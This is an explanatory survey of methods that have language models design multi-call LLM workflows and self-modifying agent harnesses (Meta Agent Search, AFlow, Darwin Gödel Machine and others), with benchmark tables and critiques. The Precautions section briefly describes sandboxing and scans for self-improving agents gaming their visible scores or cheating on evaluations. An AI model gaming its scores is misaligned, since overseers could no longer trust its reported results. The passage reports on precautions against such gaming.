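# Automated design of LLM workflows: code search, trained generators and their trade-offs

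## Workflows, and what it means to design them automatically

An agentic workflow, or workflow for short, is a program that solves a task through several calls to a large language model, with ordinary code, tools or checks between the calls. A coding assistant, for example, may fetch the relevant files, ask the model for an edit, run the tests, and call the model again if they fail. Engineers have mostly written such programs by hand. In automatic workflow design, a language model writes the program too, and researchers study which methods work and when the results justify the expense.

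*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes workflows, which follow a predefined process, from autonomous agents, which choose each action as they go. That distinction has since become less clear. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) treats both as workflows that differ in how much of their structure is fixed beforehand.

### A small example

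The workflow below is for mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. It drafts three answers, checks each one by running code, and takes a vote.

```
def solve(problem):
    votes = []
    for i in range(3):
        draft = llm("Solve this step by step.", problem)
        code = llm("Write Python that computes the answer.", problem)
        output = run_python(code)
        if output != draft.answer:
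            draft = llm("Draft and program disagree. Find the error.",
                        problem, draft, output)
        votes.append(draft.answer)
    return most_common(votes)
```

Each pass through the loop makes two model calls, or three if the draft and the program disagree, so one question takes six to nine calls. The Python interpreter does the arithmetic for the check, and the last line does a count without a model call. A *workflow run* is one execution of the whole program on one question.

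The example is invented, but automatic search has produced a similar one. The best workflow that Zhang and colleagues found for competition mathematics writes and runs a Python program, has the model turn the output into a written solution, collects three more solutions without code, and asks the model to choose one of the four.

The standard vocabulary comes from graphs. A *node* is one model call with four settings: the model, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and the output format. The solver above has three nodes, for drafting, programming and repair. *Edges* determine the order of the calls and what passes between them. In the solver, they are the loop, the `if`, and the passing of `output` to the repair prompt. Yue and colleagues use "node" more broadly, so running the Python code would also count as one. An *operator* is a ready-made step that a workflow can call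 like a library function. Zhang and colleagues supply seven: Generate, Format, Review and Revise, Ensemble, Test, Programmer, and a catch-all called Custom. Programmer, for instance, has a model write Python code, runs it, and starts over if it crashes, for at most three attempts.

Usually one model, the *meta-agent*, writes the program, and a different model, the *executor*, answers the `llm()` calls inside it. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, used GPT-4o to design workflows for GPT-3.5, and Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to design for GPT-4o-mini, among others. The executor is the cheaper model because it has to run the program on every question, whereas the meta-agent writes it only once.

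### Why designers moved from graphs to code

Some earlier systems represented a workflow as a graph, with prompts at the nodes and messages travelling along the edges, or as layers of model calls connected like a neural network. They then searched for better workflows by adjusting the connections. Zhang and colleagues object that a basic directed acyclic graph (one with no loops) cannot naturally express conditions or parallel steps without additions such as Petri nets, and that neural networks don't allow precise enough control over execution. Python has loops and branches built in, and launching several calls at once takes one line of code.

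Self-refinement, a common design, illustrates the difference. Hu and colleagues write it as one short function. The executor answers, and a critic call looks for mistakes. The loop stops once the critic marks the answer correct. Otherwise, the executor tries again with the criticism added to its prompt, up to five times. An acyclic graph of the same procedure would need five copies of the critique and revision steps, with an exit after each critique.

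Hu and colleagues give further reasons to represent workflows as code. Python is Turing complete, so a search over Python programs could in theory reach any workflow. People can read and debug the result, and the meta-agent can build on existing libraries. Language models are also trained on a lot of code, whereas a graph notation invented for one project is unfamiliar to them. In Hu and colleagues' system, the meta-agent gets under 100 lines of helper code and has to write a single function, `forward`, that takes a question and returns an answer.

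Code is now the usual way to represent a workflow. In *GRAFT* (2026), every candidate is an executable Python program. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) splits each workflow into a Python file for orchestration and another for prompts. Anthropic's Claude Code tool also has a feature that uses code this way. According to its documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the model writes a JavaScript program that calls other copies of the model. Loops, branches and intermediate results stay in the script, and only the final answer returns to the model's context window, the text it can process at one time.

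More freedom can also make good designs harder to find. *ADIAS* (2026) compares designers that may edit only prompts, those that may edit a fixed list of components, and those that may rewrite all the code. Rewriting all the code has the greatest potential, but useful designs may be extremely rare among all possible program edits, and a search with a small evaluation budget may never find one. Yue and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which a restricted workflow language lets software reject broken designs before they are run but may also exclude the best design. Operators are a compromise, since the meta-agent still writes code but starts from parts that already work.

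### The design problem

Zhang and colleagues state the problem in one line:

$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in \mathcal{S}} G(W, T)$$

Here $T$ is the task, in practice a collection of questions with known answers; $G(W, T)$ is the score of workflow $W$ on $T$; and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all workflows the method can express. Hu and colleagues divide every design method into three matching parts.

If everything may vary, the *search space* $\mathcal{S}$ covers every choice of model, prompt, temperature and output format at every node, combined with every way of connecting the nodes. Zhang and colleagues shrink it by fixing the model, temperature and format, which leaves only the prompts and the code to search. Prompt tuning, as in the DSPy system, is the special case in which the program is fixed and only the instructions and worked examples inside its nodes change, so it cannot add a missing check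 or branch.

The *search algorithm* chooses which candidate to try next, based on the scores so far. It has to balance refining good designs with trying new ones. *GRAFT* keeps a population of programs, varies them for a limited number of rounds, and returns the one with the highest score. Meta Agent Search, by Hu and colleagues, keeps an archive of past designs, and AFlow keeps a tree of them.

The *evaluation function*, $G$, is most often accuracy. Hu and colleagues note that it could also include cost, latency or safety, though they optimised performance alone. Yue and colleagues include cost by writing the objective as the expected value of $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is the quality of a run, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda$ is the weight the designer puts on saving money. With $\lambda = 0$, a workflow that makes ninety calls beats one that makes three even if it scores only a tenth of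 a point higher.

Nobody can compute $G$ over every question a workflow will face, so the search uses an estimate whose quality depends on the data.

### Question sets, and the designs to beat

Researchers split their labelled questions into two sets. The search scores candidate workflows on a *validation set*, and the researchers then evaluate the best one on a *test set* that the search did not use. Zhang and colleagues used a fifth of their questions for validation. Hu and colleagues mostly used 128 questions for validation and 800 for testing.

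These validation sets are small. On 128 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a search that keeps the best of thirty such scores will tend to keep one inflated by luck. HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, has only 164 items. A one-to-four split leaves 33 of them for design, so each item changes the accuracy by about three points.

Automatic methods have to beat a handful of hand-made designs:

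- **Chain-of-thought** tells the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
- **Self-consistency** asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer.
- **Self-refine** has the model criticise its own answer and revise it, over several rounds.
- **Debate** sets several models, or several personas of one model, to argue before they settle on an answer.

Zhang and colleagues ran all four in 2024 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model of that year, on the six question sets used throughout this literature. They scored mathematics by the percentage of problems solved, code by the percentage of programs that passed the tests on the first attempt, and reading by F1 (word overlap with the reference answer).

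| Question set | Content | One plain call | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency (5 answers) | Self-refine (up to 3 rounds) | Debate (personas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 89.6 | 92.8 |
| MATH | Competition problems, hardest level | 48.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | 87.0 | 88.6 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| MBPP | Short Python tasks | 71.8 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 69.8 | 73.6 |
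| DROP | Counting and comparing facts in a passage | 68.3 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 70.2 | 74.4 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several documents | 68.1 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 60.8 | 69.2 |
| Average | | 72.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 75.1 |

Chain-of-thought prompting adds ten points on DROP and almost nothing on the other five datasets. A typical DROP item gives a passage on foreign residents of Bahrain and asks which two nationalities were present in equal numbers. Self-refine does worse on average than a single plain call, presumably because a model told to find fault with a correct answer sometimes changes it. The ranking also depends on the model and the task. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on multilingual school mathematics, chain-of-thought, self-consistency and self-refine all scored about 28%, and debate scored 39%. A claim that an automatic method "beats hand-made designs" therefore means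 little unless we know which designs it was compared with, and on which model.

The choice of question set matters just as much. A plain call to GPT-4o-mini solved 92.7% of GSM8K, which left a workflow at most 7.3 points to gain. In a preliminary experiment, *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) compared a single agent with a workflow that a language model had built for the same task. The single agent was 12% more accurate and cheaper on the original questions, but the workflow did better on more complex tasks composed for the experiment, with compute matched.

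### Who designs, and how often

Methods differ in whether they train the meta-agent. *BayesFlow* (2026) separates training-free methods, in which a pre-trained model improves designs over repeated rounds with its weights unchanged, from methods that use supervised or reinforcement learning to tune a model to produce better workflows. Meta Agent Search and AFlow are training-free. ScoreFlow runs sampled workflows, converts their scores into preferences between them, and trains a generator on those preferences. A training-free method can switch to a better meta-agent as soon as one is released, but each new search starts without what earlier searches found unless someone adds it to the prompt. A trained generator keeps what it learned in its weights, but training it adds an upfront cost.

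Methods also differ in how many questions one design serves. A *task-level* workflow handles every question of a given kind, such as all of GSM8K. A *query-level* workflow handles a single question, so an easy sum might get one call and a hard one the full sequence of drafting, checking and voting. *FlowBank* (2026) points out that a task-level search explores many candidates but deploys only one, while a query-level generator requires extra inference for every question.

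These choices are separate. ScoreFlow is trained and query-level, but a trained designer can also revise one workflow for a whole task over several rounds. A general-purpose model can also write a workflow for a single request with no search and no labelled questions. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes Claude Code working this way, and users can save the script and run it again on similar jobs.

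Yue and colleagues use finer terms for when a workflow's structure becomes final. *Offline* means before deployment, *pre-execution* means after the question arrives but before the run starts, and *in-execution* means during the run. They also classify workflows by how much can change once a question arrives: nothing, the *selection* of parts from a fixed larger design, the *generation* of a new structure, or the *editing* of a structure already in use. AFlow and Meta Agent Search are offline, and their workflows don't change once a question arrives. ScoreFlow is pre-execution generation, although it was trained offline.

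A workflow can branch and still be static. The solver above calls for a repair only when the draft and program disagree, but Yue and colleagues would call it static because its author wrote that rule in advance. It would become dynamic if a model could look at a failed run and add a checking step. More flexibility also brings new ways to fail. Selecting from a larger design preserves that design's soundness but cannot add a check the design lacks, and editing during a run needs stopping rules and a spending cap to prevent looping.

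A second survey, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2026), has the same main title as the paper by Hu and colleagues. It sorts 33 methods by what they optimise, how they search, how they represent a workflow, and what feedback they use. Feedback ranges from a bare score to a written critique, and methods differ greatly in how much of it they need.

### What it costs

Automated workflow design has four common costs, and published comparisons often include only some of them. The first is the design calls, in which the meta-agent writes candidate workflows. The second is running those candidates on labelled data to score them. The third is training, which applies only to trained generators; these also need workflow runs to produce their rewards or examples. The fourth is use after deployment, which covers every call the finished workflow makes on real questions, plus a new design call for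 each question if the method is query-level.

The compute needed to score candidate workflows is easy to underestimate. In most domains, Meta Agent Search tried thirty new candidates on 128 validation questions, which comes to 3,840 workflow runs before the final test, and each run may contain many model calls. That adds nearly four runs per question if the chosen workflow is later used on a thousand real questions, but a negligible amount if it is used on a million. More scoring does not reliably produce a better workflow either. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026) tracked AFlow over successive rounds and found that its total evaluation tokens rose steeply while test performance improved minimally or even fell.

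The cost of use does not shrink in this way, because every question adds to it. Anthropic warns that its dynamic workflows often use more tokens. It says they suit complex, high-value tasks and that most traditional coding jobs do not need a panel of five reviewers.

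## Searching over programs with an untrained model: Meta Agent Search

In machine learning, learned components have tended to replace hand-made ones. Engineers once wrote the rules computer vision systems used to detect edges and shapes. Neural networks now learn those features from data, and automated search has found better network designs than people had. Hu and colleagues expect the same to happen with workflows. They argue that many useful building blocks are still undiscovered, and that people would take a long time to find good combinations of even the known ones.

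"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" argues for searching over code because Python can express a wide range of workflows and strong models write it well. It also cites a practical advantage, that the method needs no GPUs because every model call goes through a commercial API. A run cost about $500 on the paper's first question set and about $300 on each of the others, mostly for the GPT-3.5 calls that scored the candidates. The paper also counts readable programs as a safety advantage, since people can audit an explicit workflow.

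Meta Agent Search is *open-ended*, a term from research on systems that keep producing new things with no fixed end point. The meta-agent is instructed to look for "interestingly new" designs as well as high scores. The archive also keeps weak designs, in case a later design can reuse parts of them.

### How the search works

1. The researchers fill an archive with hand-made designs, such as chain-of-thought and debate, and their scores. This step is optional.
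2. The meta-agent receives the archive, the helper code, a description of the task with a sample question, and a list of common coding mistakes. It describes a new design in words, names it, and writes the `forward` function.
3. The meta-agent reviews its proposal twice. In the first review it looks for bugs and compares the design with the archive, and it proposes something else if the design is too familiar. In the second it checks the code against the list of common mistakes.
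4. The program runs on the validation questions. If it crashes, the meta-agent gets the error message and repairs the code, up to five times.
5. The design and its score go into the archive, and the cycle returns to step 2 until the iterations run out.

The meta-agent receives a design's score, such as 41%, but not which questions the design got wrong or why. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes information and suggest letting the meta-agent read the logs. AFlow criticises the search for following a single line of attempts, and later experiments cast doubt on whether the archive helps.

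### The ARC puzzles

The first test was ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The executor answers by writing a program for the rule. Two helper functions let a workflow test that program on the example grids and run it on the new one. The test used only easy puzzles with small grids, 20 for validation and 60 for testing, and every design ran five times on each set to average out randomness. GPT-4o designed the workflows over 25 iterations, and GPT-3.5 executed them.

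The best design built on earlier ones. In iteration 3 the meta-agent wrote a workflow that produces several answers, refines them and combines the best, and many later designs copied this pattern. Iteration 5 added feedback from several sources. Iteration 11 added expert reviewers that each judge one quality, such as efficiency or simplicity, and iteration 12 added a reviewer that imitates human feedback. None of these ideas scored well when first introduced.

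The final design combines them all. It generates five programs and drops any that solve none of the example grids. Each remaining program gets one simulated human review and three expert reviews, then three rounds of revision. A final model call compares the three programs that solve the most examples and writes the answer. The design uses up to 41 model calls per attempt, compared with five for self-consistency.

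The design solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for self-consistency, the best hand-made design. On 60 puzzles that is roughly eight solved versus five, and the 95% intervals (±3.9 and ±3.2 points) overlap. The researchers also picked their top three designs by test accuracy, which favours designs that scored well by chance. An interval of ±3.9 implies a standard error of about two points, so the highest-scoring of 25 equally good designs could score as much as four points above its true accuracy.

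The published code also has a bug that scrambles the reviews. To remove repetition before each revision, the program splits the reviews into words and stores them in a Python set. A set doesn't preserve order or keep duplicates, so the executor receives a jumble of distinct words instead of sentences. Hu and colleagues credit the design's complex feedback for its success, but this bug makes it more likely that much of the gain came from the five attempts and the automatic checks against the example grids.

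### Reading, mathematics and general knowledge

The researchers then ran a separate search, with the same two models and 30 iterations, on each of four question sets: DROP, MGSM (school mathematics problems in several languages), MMLU (general knowledge across many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For GPQA they had only 32 validation and 166 test questions, so they evaluated each design five times. They compared the results with seven hand-made designs and with OPRO, which uses a model to tune only the prompt. Scores are F1 for DROP and accuracy for the others, all from 2024 with GPT-3.5 as the executor.

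| Question set | Best hand-made design | Prompt optimisation (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 (role assignment) | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 (debate) | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 (self-consistency) | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 (self-refine) | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are far larger than the margins of error, but those on MMLU and GPQA are not, because rewriting the whole program scored only about two points higher than prompt optimisation and each score has an interval of about ±3.2 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many MMLU and GPQA questions, whereas its errors in reading and mathematics were mostly slips that a workflow could catch. They expect the knowledge problem to shrink as models improve. However, better models also make fewer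 slips, which leaves less for a workflow to fix.

The last column shows results from a search that started with an empty archive. Seeding the archive with known designs helped on three sets, but on MGSM the search from scratch did 14 points better. The researchers suggest that without examples to imitate, the meta-agent explored more varied ways of reasoning. The gap could also be due to chance. The published intervals reflect uncertainty over test questions but not over repeated searches, so two runs with the same settings might also end far apart.

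An outside group, Zheng, Nassar and colleagues (2025), compared Meta Agent Search with their own variant in *MedDCR*. The task was medical coding, which turns clinical notes into the standard diagnosis and procedure codes that hospitals use for billing. Their search ran for 100 iterations, showed the designer only the five best and three most recent workflows, and added a written critique to each score. With GPT-4o as the executor, Meta Agent Search reached an F1 of 0.43 on expert-labelled notes, against 0.41 for self-consistency and 0.47 for the variant. On a second, synthetic set of notes, Meta Agent Search scored 0.43 and self-consistency 0.44. A conventional classifier trained for the task scored 0.48 on the expert-labelled notes, ahead of every workflow that used GPT-4o. With GPT-5, the variant scored 0.51 on those notes.

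Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Without the five best workflows in the prompt, the F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.38, and without the three most recent it fell to 0.34. Removing the written critique made no difference. Both lower scores are worse than that of plain self-consistency, so the search selected a worse design than one already in the starting archive. The drops may therefore partly reflect noise in how the final workflow was selected.

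### Do the designs transfer?

If a search finds general principles, its designs should also work on questions and models it never used. Hu and colleagues tested the three best designs from the MGSM search on other math datasets, still with GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, the best of them solved 69.5%, against 43.6% for debate, the strongest hand-made design. On a harder variant, GSM-Hard, it solved 31.2% against 18.0%. On two easier sets of word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv, the best hand-made designs scored 78.5% and 89.2%, and the transferred designs added at most four points.

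The search used MGSM, which consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, so GSM8K is closely related to it. The gain also depends on the executor. GPT-4o-mini came out the same year at less than a third of GPT-3.5's price, and it solves 92.7% of GSM8K with one plain call, as the previous section's table shows.

Outside mathematics the results are mixed. All three designs beat the hand-made ones on DROP, with F1 scores of 70.4 to 71.9 against 65.8, though the search on DROP itself had reached 79.4. On MMLU they scored 62.4%, 67.0% and 64.8%, against 65.9% for self-consistency. The design that had done best on mathematics scored lowest, below all seven hand-made designs. On GPQA all three scored between 28.6% and 29.9%, below self-refine at 31.6%. Most of the gaps on MMLU and GPQA are within the margin of error, which suggests the designs matched the baselines there. The paper's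 claim that they "consistently outperform the baselines" is too strong.

The researchers also moved the three best ARC designs to other models from 2024. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Design | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made design for that model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
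| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

The design that won with GPT-3.5 is the weakest of the three on every other model, and it falls behind self-refine on both Claude models. The design that came third with GPT-3.5 is the best on all three newer models, by nine points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 is poor at judging and revising its own answers and so needs elaborate feedback, while stronger models do better with simple feedback and more revision. The three designs also scored almost the same on GPT-3.5, so their ranking there may have meant little. Either way, anyone who searches with a cheap executor and then deploys a better one should keep several of the top designs and retest them on the new model.

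### Improving the designer itself

The meta-agent in Meta Agent Search never changes. Hu and colleagues pointed out that it is itself an agent, so the same kind of search could improve it too. Hu, Lu and Clune then helped run the first large test of that idea, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It started with a simple coding agent that could run shell commands and edit files, and had the agent rewrite its own Python code. The original Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, whereas the Darwin version tests each change on coding tasks. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. Any new version that can still edit code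 joins the archive.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a step that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best. When the researchers kept the designer fixed, as in Meta Agent Search, progress came early and then tapered off. The headline scores come from tasks that the search used, which inflates them. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent with o3-mini as the executor scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full set. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

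The Darwin Gödel Machine still cannot rewrite some of its own parts, including the rules for keeping the archive and picking the next agent to modify, and a hand-written procedure that turns test logs into instructions for the next change. It also relies on the task needing the same skill as self-modification, which is true of fixing code but not of reviewing papers. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the task-solving agent and the agent that modifies it into one program and let the system rewrite both. They ran each method five times for 100 iterations on two tasks: predicting whether conferences accepted papers, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. On the paper decisions, the full system reached a median of 71% correct, while a version with a fixed designer, modelled on Meta Agent Search, stayed at 0%. This gap overstates the difference in ability,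 since the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. On the robot task, the full system scored 0.372 and the fixed-designer version 0.213.

The same researchers tested whether a better designer also helps with a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the designers fixed and gave each 50 iterations. The original designer produced no improvement, with a median test score of 0%, while designers that had evolved on the first two tasks reached 63%. Transferring the evolved designer without the agent that solves the task gave almost the same gain (62 points). But the advantage may be mostly a head start. When the designer could keep changing for 200 iterations, systems that started from scratch reached 61% and those with the evolved designer reached 64%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

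*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-built loop with a strong coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The agent searched over *harnesses*, the code around a model that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. It had a folder with the code, scores and full run logs of every earlier attempt, and it chose what to read. A typical run tried about 60 harnesses in 20 iterations. On three text classification tasks with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the harness it found averaged 48.6% accuracy, against 40.9% for the best hand-made one. Most of that gain came from one task, predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. Median accuracy was 50.0% when the agent could read the logs and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. In 2024, Hu and colleagues had suggested letting the agent read such logs.

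Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, removed the separate designer. One model solves 60 tasks from five benchmarks, reads its own records, and edits the program that runs it, starting from 49 lines of Python. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 had each gained about five points on tasks not used in the process. Three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of one another, which is stronger evidence of reliability than a single run. The evolved programs were on par with Codex and Claude Code, which engineers built for such models. Weaker models benefited less. GLM-5.3-Flash gained about two points, within the margin of error, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score.

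Xu also capped the number of lines each round could add, because in early trials without a cap the program filled up with tricks that worked only for individual tasks. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), other successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine include the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for a whole family of descendants, and Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

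### Precautions

All of these methods run code that a model wrote, perhaps without anyone having read it. Hu and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the models of 2024 would write deliberately malicious code, but they warned that a badly written program could still do damage. They ran every generated program in an isolated container, inspected the code by hand for harmful behaviour, and put warnings in their public release. In systems that modify themselves, a bad edit can also break the search, so the survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) calls for strict isolation.

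The Darwin Gödel Machine ran inside a sandbox with time limits, and its archive let the researchers trace every change. The *Hyperagents* experiments also blocked general network access and hid the test tasks from the agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that hiding the test tasks does not stop a system from gaming the scores it can see. Xu used a script to scan every evaluation record for cheating and had other agents check the suspicious ones. They confirmed no cases.

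## Searching from tested building blocks: AFlow and its successors

Meta Agent Search lets the meta-agent write almost any program and shows it every earlier attempt. Zhang and colleagues, who built AFlow, object to both choices. They argue that a search can realistically test only a few dozen of a practically unlimited number of programs, and that a prompt containing every past workflow accumulates details irrelevant to the next edit.

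Their example is the best design that Meta Agent Search found for HotpotQA, a program of 14 calls. Three expert personas answer the question, a fourth call is told to retrieve facts from a knowledge base, a fifth verifies them, and the three experts revise. The program repeats the retrieval, verification and revision, and a last call merges everything. No knowledge base is connected, so the "retrieval" call can only return what the model remembers or makes up. Meta Agent Search scored 64.5 on HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, against 68.1 for one plain call.

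AFlow narrows the search by having the meta-agent change only the prompts and the code. Operators let it add a vote or a code check in one line. AFlow stores past edits in a tree, so the meta-agent sees only the history of the workflow it is about to change.

### From a blank template to a scored edit

The search starts from a template that makes one model call with no prompt. AFlow sets aside a fifth of the questions for validation, runs the blank template on them five times, and keeps the questions whose scores vary most between runs. The stated aim is to save compute. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong presumably do little to distinguish candidate workflows.

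AFlow then begins each round by choosing a parent workflow. The meta-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 experiments, receives the parent's code and prompts, the edits already tried on it with their results, and logs of questions the parent got wrong with the expected answers. It may make one modification, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores. It then records the edit, the score and whether the new workflow scored higher than its parent, and the meta-agent receives this record the next time that parent is chosen. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the three best workflows have not improved for five rounds.

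Zhang and colleagues call this a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, the method that game programs such as AlphaGo use to choose moves. In the standard version, each node is a position in an unfinished game. Each pass walks down the tree from the root, favouring moves with good average results or few visits, then plays the game to the end and updates the averages of every position on the path. In AFlow, each node is a complete workflow that can be run. AFlow draws the next parent from a short list of the best workflows so far, without walking down from the root or counting visits, and passes the record of each edit back only to that parent. This is closer to hill climbing from several starting points with a record of past edits.

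### Choosing the parent

The short list holds the top three workflows and the initial one, which is always eligible so that the search can start over if it gets stuck. Workflow $i$, with score $s_i$, has this chance of selection:

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{\exp(\alpha (s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(\alpha (s_j - s_{\max}))}$$

Here $n$ is the number of workflows on the list and $s_{\max}$ is the best score. The first term splits a fraction $\lambda = 0.2$ of the probability equally among the workflows. The second distributes the rest according to score, and $\alpha = 0.4$ determines how strongly a better score counts.

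If three workflows score 90, 85 and 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, the exponentials are 1, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-16}$, which is practically zero. The best workflow is then selected with probability $0.067 + 0.8 \times 0.881 = 0.77$. If the same scores are entered as 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, the exponentials are 1, 0.98 and 0.85, so the scores hardly affect which workflow is selected.

| Workflow | Chance if scores run from 0 to 100 | Chance if scores run from 0 to 1 |
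|---|---|---|
| Scores 90% | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Scores 85% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Scores 50% | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The paper does not specify whether scores enter the formula as fractions or percentages. Its appendix prints a log of the search on the MATH competition problems, with every score given as a fraction such as 0.5244. If AFlow uses those fractions directly, it picks almost at random from its short list, and only the cut to the top three favours good workflows. The appendix also swaps the two constants, with $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, which on the percentage scale would give selection probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.13.

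Real candidates also have closer scores than those in this example. The three best workflows in the MATH log scored 55.1%, 53.8% and 53.1%. With the main text's constants, the chances of selection among these three are 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24 if scores are percentages, and about a third each if scores are fractions.

### A search on school mathematics

AFlow's best path on GSM8K took four successful edits. Zhang and colleagues report the validation score after each edit, with GPT-4o-mini executing the workflows.

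| Round | Edit | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank template | 85.9 |
| 2 | Add an ensemble that picks one of several answers | 88.7 |
| 3 | Add a check with the Programmer operator | 91.6 |
| 8 | Prompt asks for a single number, with no units or text | 93.3 |
| 10 | Prompt asks for double-checking at each step | 93.5 |

Some edits between and after these rounds lowered accuracy. In round 5, the meta-agent added a reviewer that could change the final answer without further reasoning. In round 14, it added a step to rephrase the problem, but the rephrasing focused too much on details about discounts. The search tree kept both as failed edits of their parent workflows.

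The winning program, in simplified form, looks like this:

```
def solve(problem):
    drafts = [llm(SOLVE_PROMPT, problem) for i in range(5)]
    chosen = ensemble(problem, drafts)
    check = programmer(problem, analysis=chosen)
    if check.output:
        return check.output
    return chosen
```

If the Programmer returns any non-empty result, that result replaces the model's chosen draft. According to the operator's published code, the Programmer returns the text "error" after three failed attempts. Because that text is not empty, the workflow would return "error" as its answer when it should fall back on the draft.

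The final workflow scored 93.5% on the test questions, against 92.7% for one plain call. Most of the gain from 85.9% is therefore probably what a decent prompt would have provided anyway. The blank template had no instruction about the form of the answer, and the edit in round 8 added one.

Answer format matters on other question sets too. The best HotpotQA workflow collects three answers, picks one, and uses a last call to trim it to a short phrase, which helps because the score measures word overlap with the reference answer. On MATH, the round 2 edit added an instruction to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the score rose from 48.7% to 52.4%. The same edit added the Programmer, so we can't separate the two effects from the log. In round 8 the meta-agent went back to the blank template and added an ensemble without the format instruction, and the score dropped to 43.4%. Zhang and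 colleagues attribute the drop partly to the removal of the Programmer, but round 8 was an edit of round 1, which had no Programmer, so the missing format instruction is a better explanation.

The MATH log also shows how noisy the record is. Three edits of the round 2 workflow have the same description, which is to add an ensemble that picks the most consistent of several answers. They scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. Every score in the log is a multiple of 1/595, which fits 119 questions run five times. By that count, the edit the log lists as a success got two more answers right than its parent. A different edit scored zero in round 12, presumably because the program crashed, and the meta-agent proposed it again in the same words in round 16, when it scored 52.1%. The record attached to a parent holds only a description and a score for each edit, so it does not distinguish a bad idea from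 a good idea with a bug.

The figure of 119 is also close to a fifth of the 617 MATH problems, so the filter for high-variance questions removed very few or none of them.

### What AFlow gained

With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, AFlow averaged 80.3 on the six question sets, compared with 76.0 for self-consistency, the best hand-made design overall. Meta Agent Search, which ran for 30 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its designer, averaged 67.2.

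| Question set | Best hand-made design | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 50.8 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| HumanEval | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| DROP | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HotpotQA | 69.2 | 64.5 | 73.5 |

The largest gain, ten points, is on MBPP, the set of short Python tasks. The best workflow drafts three programs, picks one, runs it against a test, and asks the model to fix it if the test fails. MBPP has no separate public tests, so AFlow used the first test case of each problem. None of the hand-made designs ran code, so part of the gain comes from access to a test rather than a better arrangement of model calls.

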